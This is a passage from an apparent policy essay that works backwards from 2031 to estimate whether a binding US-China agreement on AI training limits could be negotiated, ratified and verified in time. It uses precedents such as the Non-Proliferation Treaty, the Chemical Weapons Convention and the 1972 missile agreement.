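The two leading powers wrote the core text of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American and Soviet officials began private talks in the autumn of 1966, tentatively agreed on the central promises by the end of the year, and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. Other states then proposed so many changes that the final text was the seventh version, but the two powers had already settled the central question privately. Before those talks, they had been stuck for about three years on an American plan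 to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies. For AI, the equivalent obstacle could well be chips or Taiwan.

**National preparation.** A government can pass laws before it knows what the other side will accept. Congress created the American satellite company, Comsat, in August 1962, before the international talks began, so American negotiators already had an organisation that could run the satellite system. For AI, each government could register advanced chips, train a small team of inspectors, and require its own developers to report large training runs and serious incidents. These steps would be useful even if the talks failed. But early preparation can also make a government's position rigid. In the Baruch Plan negotiations, the Americans had a detailed plan and never seriously considered changing its main features.

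### Working backwards from the end of 2031

The illustrative schedule below assumes the goal is a binding limit on AI training agreed between the United States and China, in force by July 2031, with a first round of inspections finished by the end of that year. The times for diplomatic steps are based roughly on the faster cases above, and those for technical work come from Scher and Thiergart, who assumed a crash programme.

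| Step | Time allowed | Latest start | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree what counts as an incident and how to report it | 1 year | December 2030 | Yes, and it could be finished in 2027 |
| Carry out the first inspections | 6 months | July 2031 | Yes, if trained inspectors are waiting |
| Ratify the agreement | 18 months | January 2030 | Perhaps, if few ratifications are required |
| Negotiate the limits | 3 years | January 2027 | Only just, and neither government has agreed to discuss limits |
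| Prepare laws and a negotiating position at home | 1 year | January 2026, if it has to come before the talks | No, so it would have to run alongside them |
| Build an inspectorate | 4 years | July 2027 | Only if the work begins long before anyone signs |
| Register and count chips | Up to 1 year | July 2030 | Yes |
| Develop trusted computers that repeat part of the declared work | 1 to 5 years | July 2030 at best, July 2026 at worst | Only if the research goes well |
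| Develop secure processors to sit beside the chips | 2 to 5 years | July 2029 at best, July 2026 at worst | Only if the research goes well, and installation would take longer |

The diplomatic steps would take six years if governments did them one after another. Governments can save a year by preparing at home while they negotiate, but that leaves no time to spare. Negotiators would also want to know that the technical checks worked before they signed in January 2030, which makes the research deadlines about 18 months earlier. Work on the slower methods would then have to start in 2027, and even that would be too late if that work took the full five years.

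Preparing the inspectorate before a treaty takes effect would save time, as it did for chemical weapons. After states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, a preparatory commission spent four years writing procedures and building the organisation, so inspections began within weeks of entry into force. For AI, the two governments could set up such a commission while still negotiating. They would risk paying for inspectors with nothing to inspect, but this would cost very little compared with a single large data centre.

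Ratification could take much longer than 18 months for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In August 1968, weeks after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the US Senate adjourned without voting on the treaty. It approved the treaty the following March, under a new president. The AI schedule faces a similar risk because Trump's term ends in January 2029, a year before the planned signature. His successor would have to finish the negotiations and then persuade two-thirds of the Senate to approve the agreement.

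A plan without slack is less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. If the talks, ratification, the inspectorate and the technical checks each had an independent 70 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance of all four doing so would be only 24 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is invented, and it is probably too high for talks on limits.

A smaller interim agreement would be easier to complete within five years. The missile agreement of 1972 came into force just under three years after the first negotiating session, and Congress approved it by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. At the same pace, the United States and China could open talks as late as August 2028 and still have an agreement in force by July 2031. It could cover only what they could check by then, such as the number of chips at large declared sites. The two governments would still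 rely largely on their spies to learn what those chips were computing.
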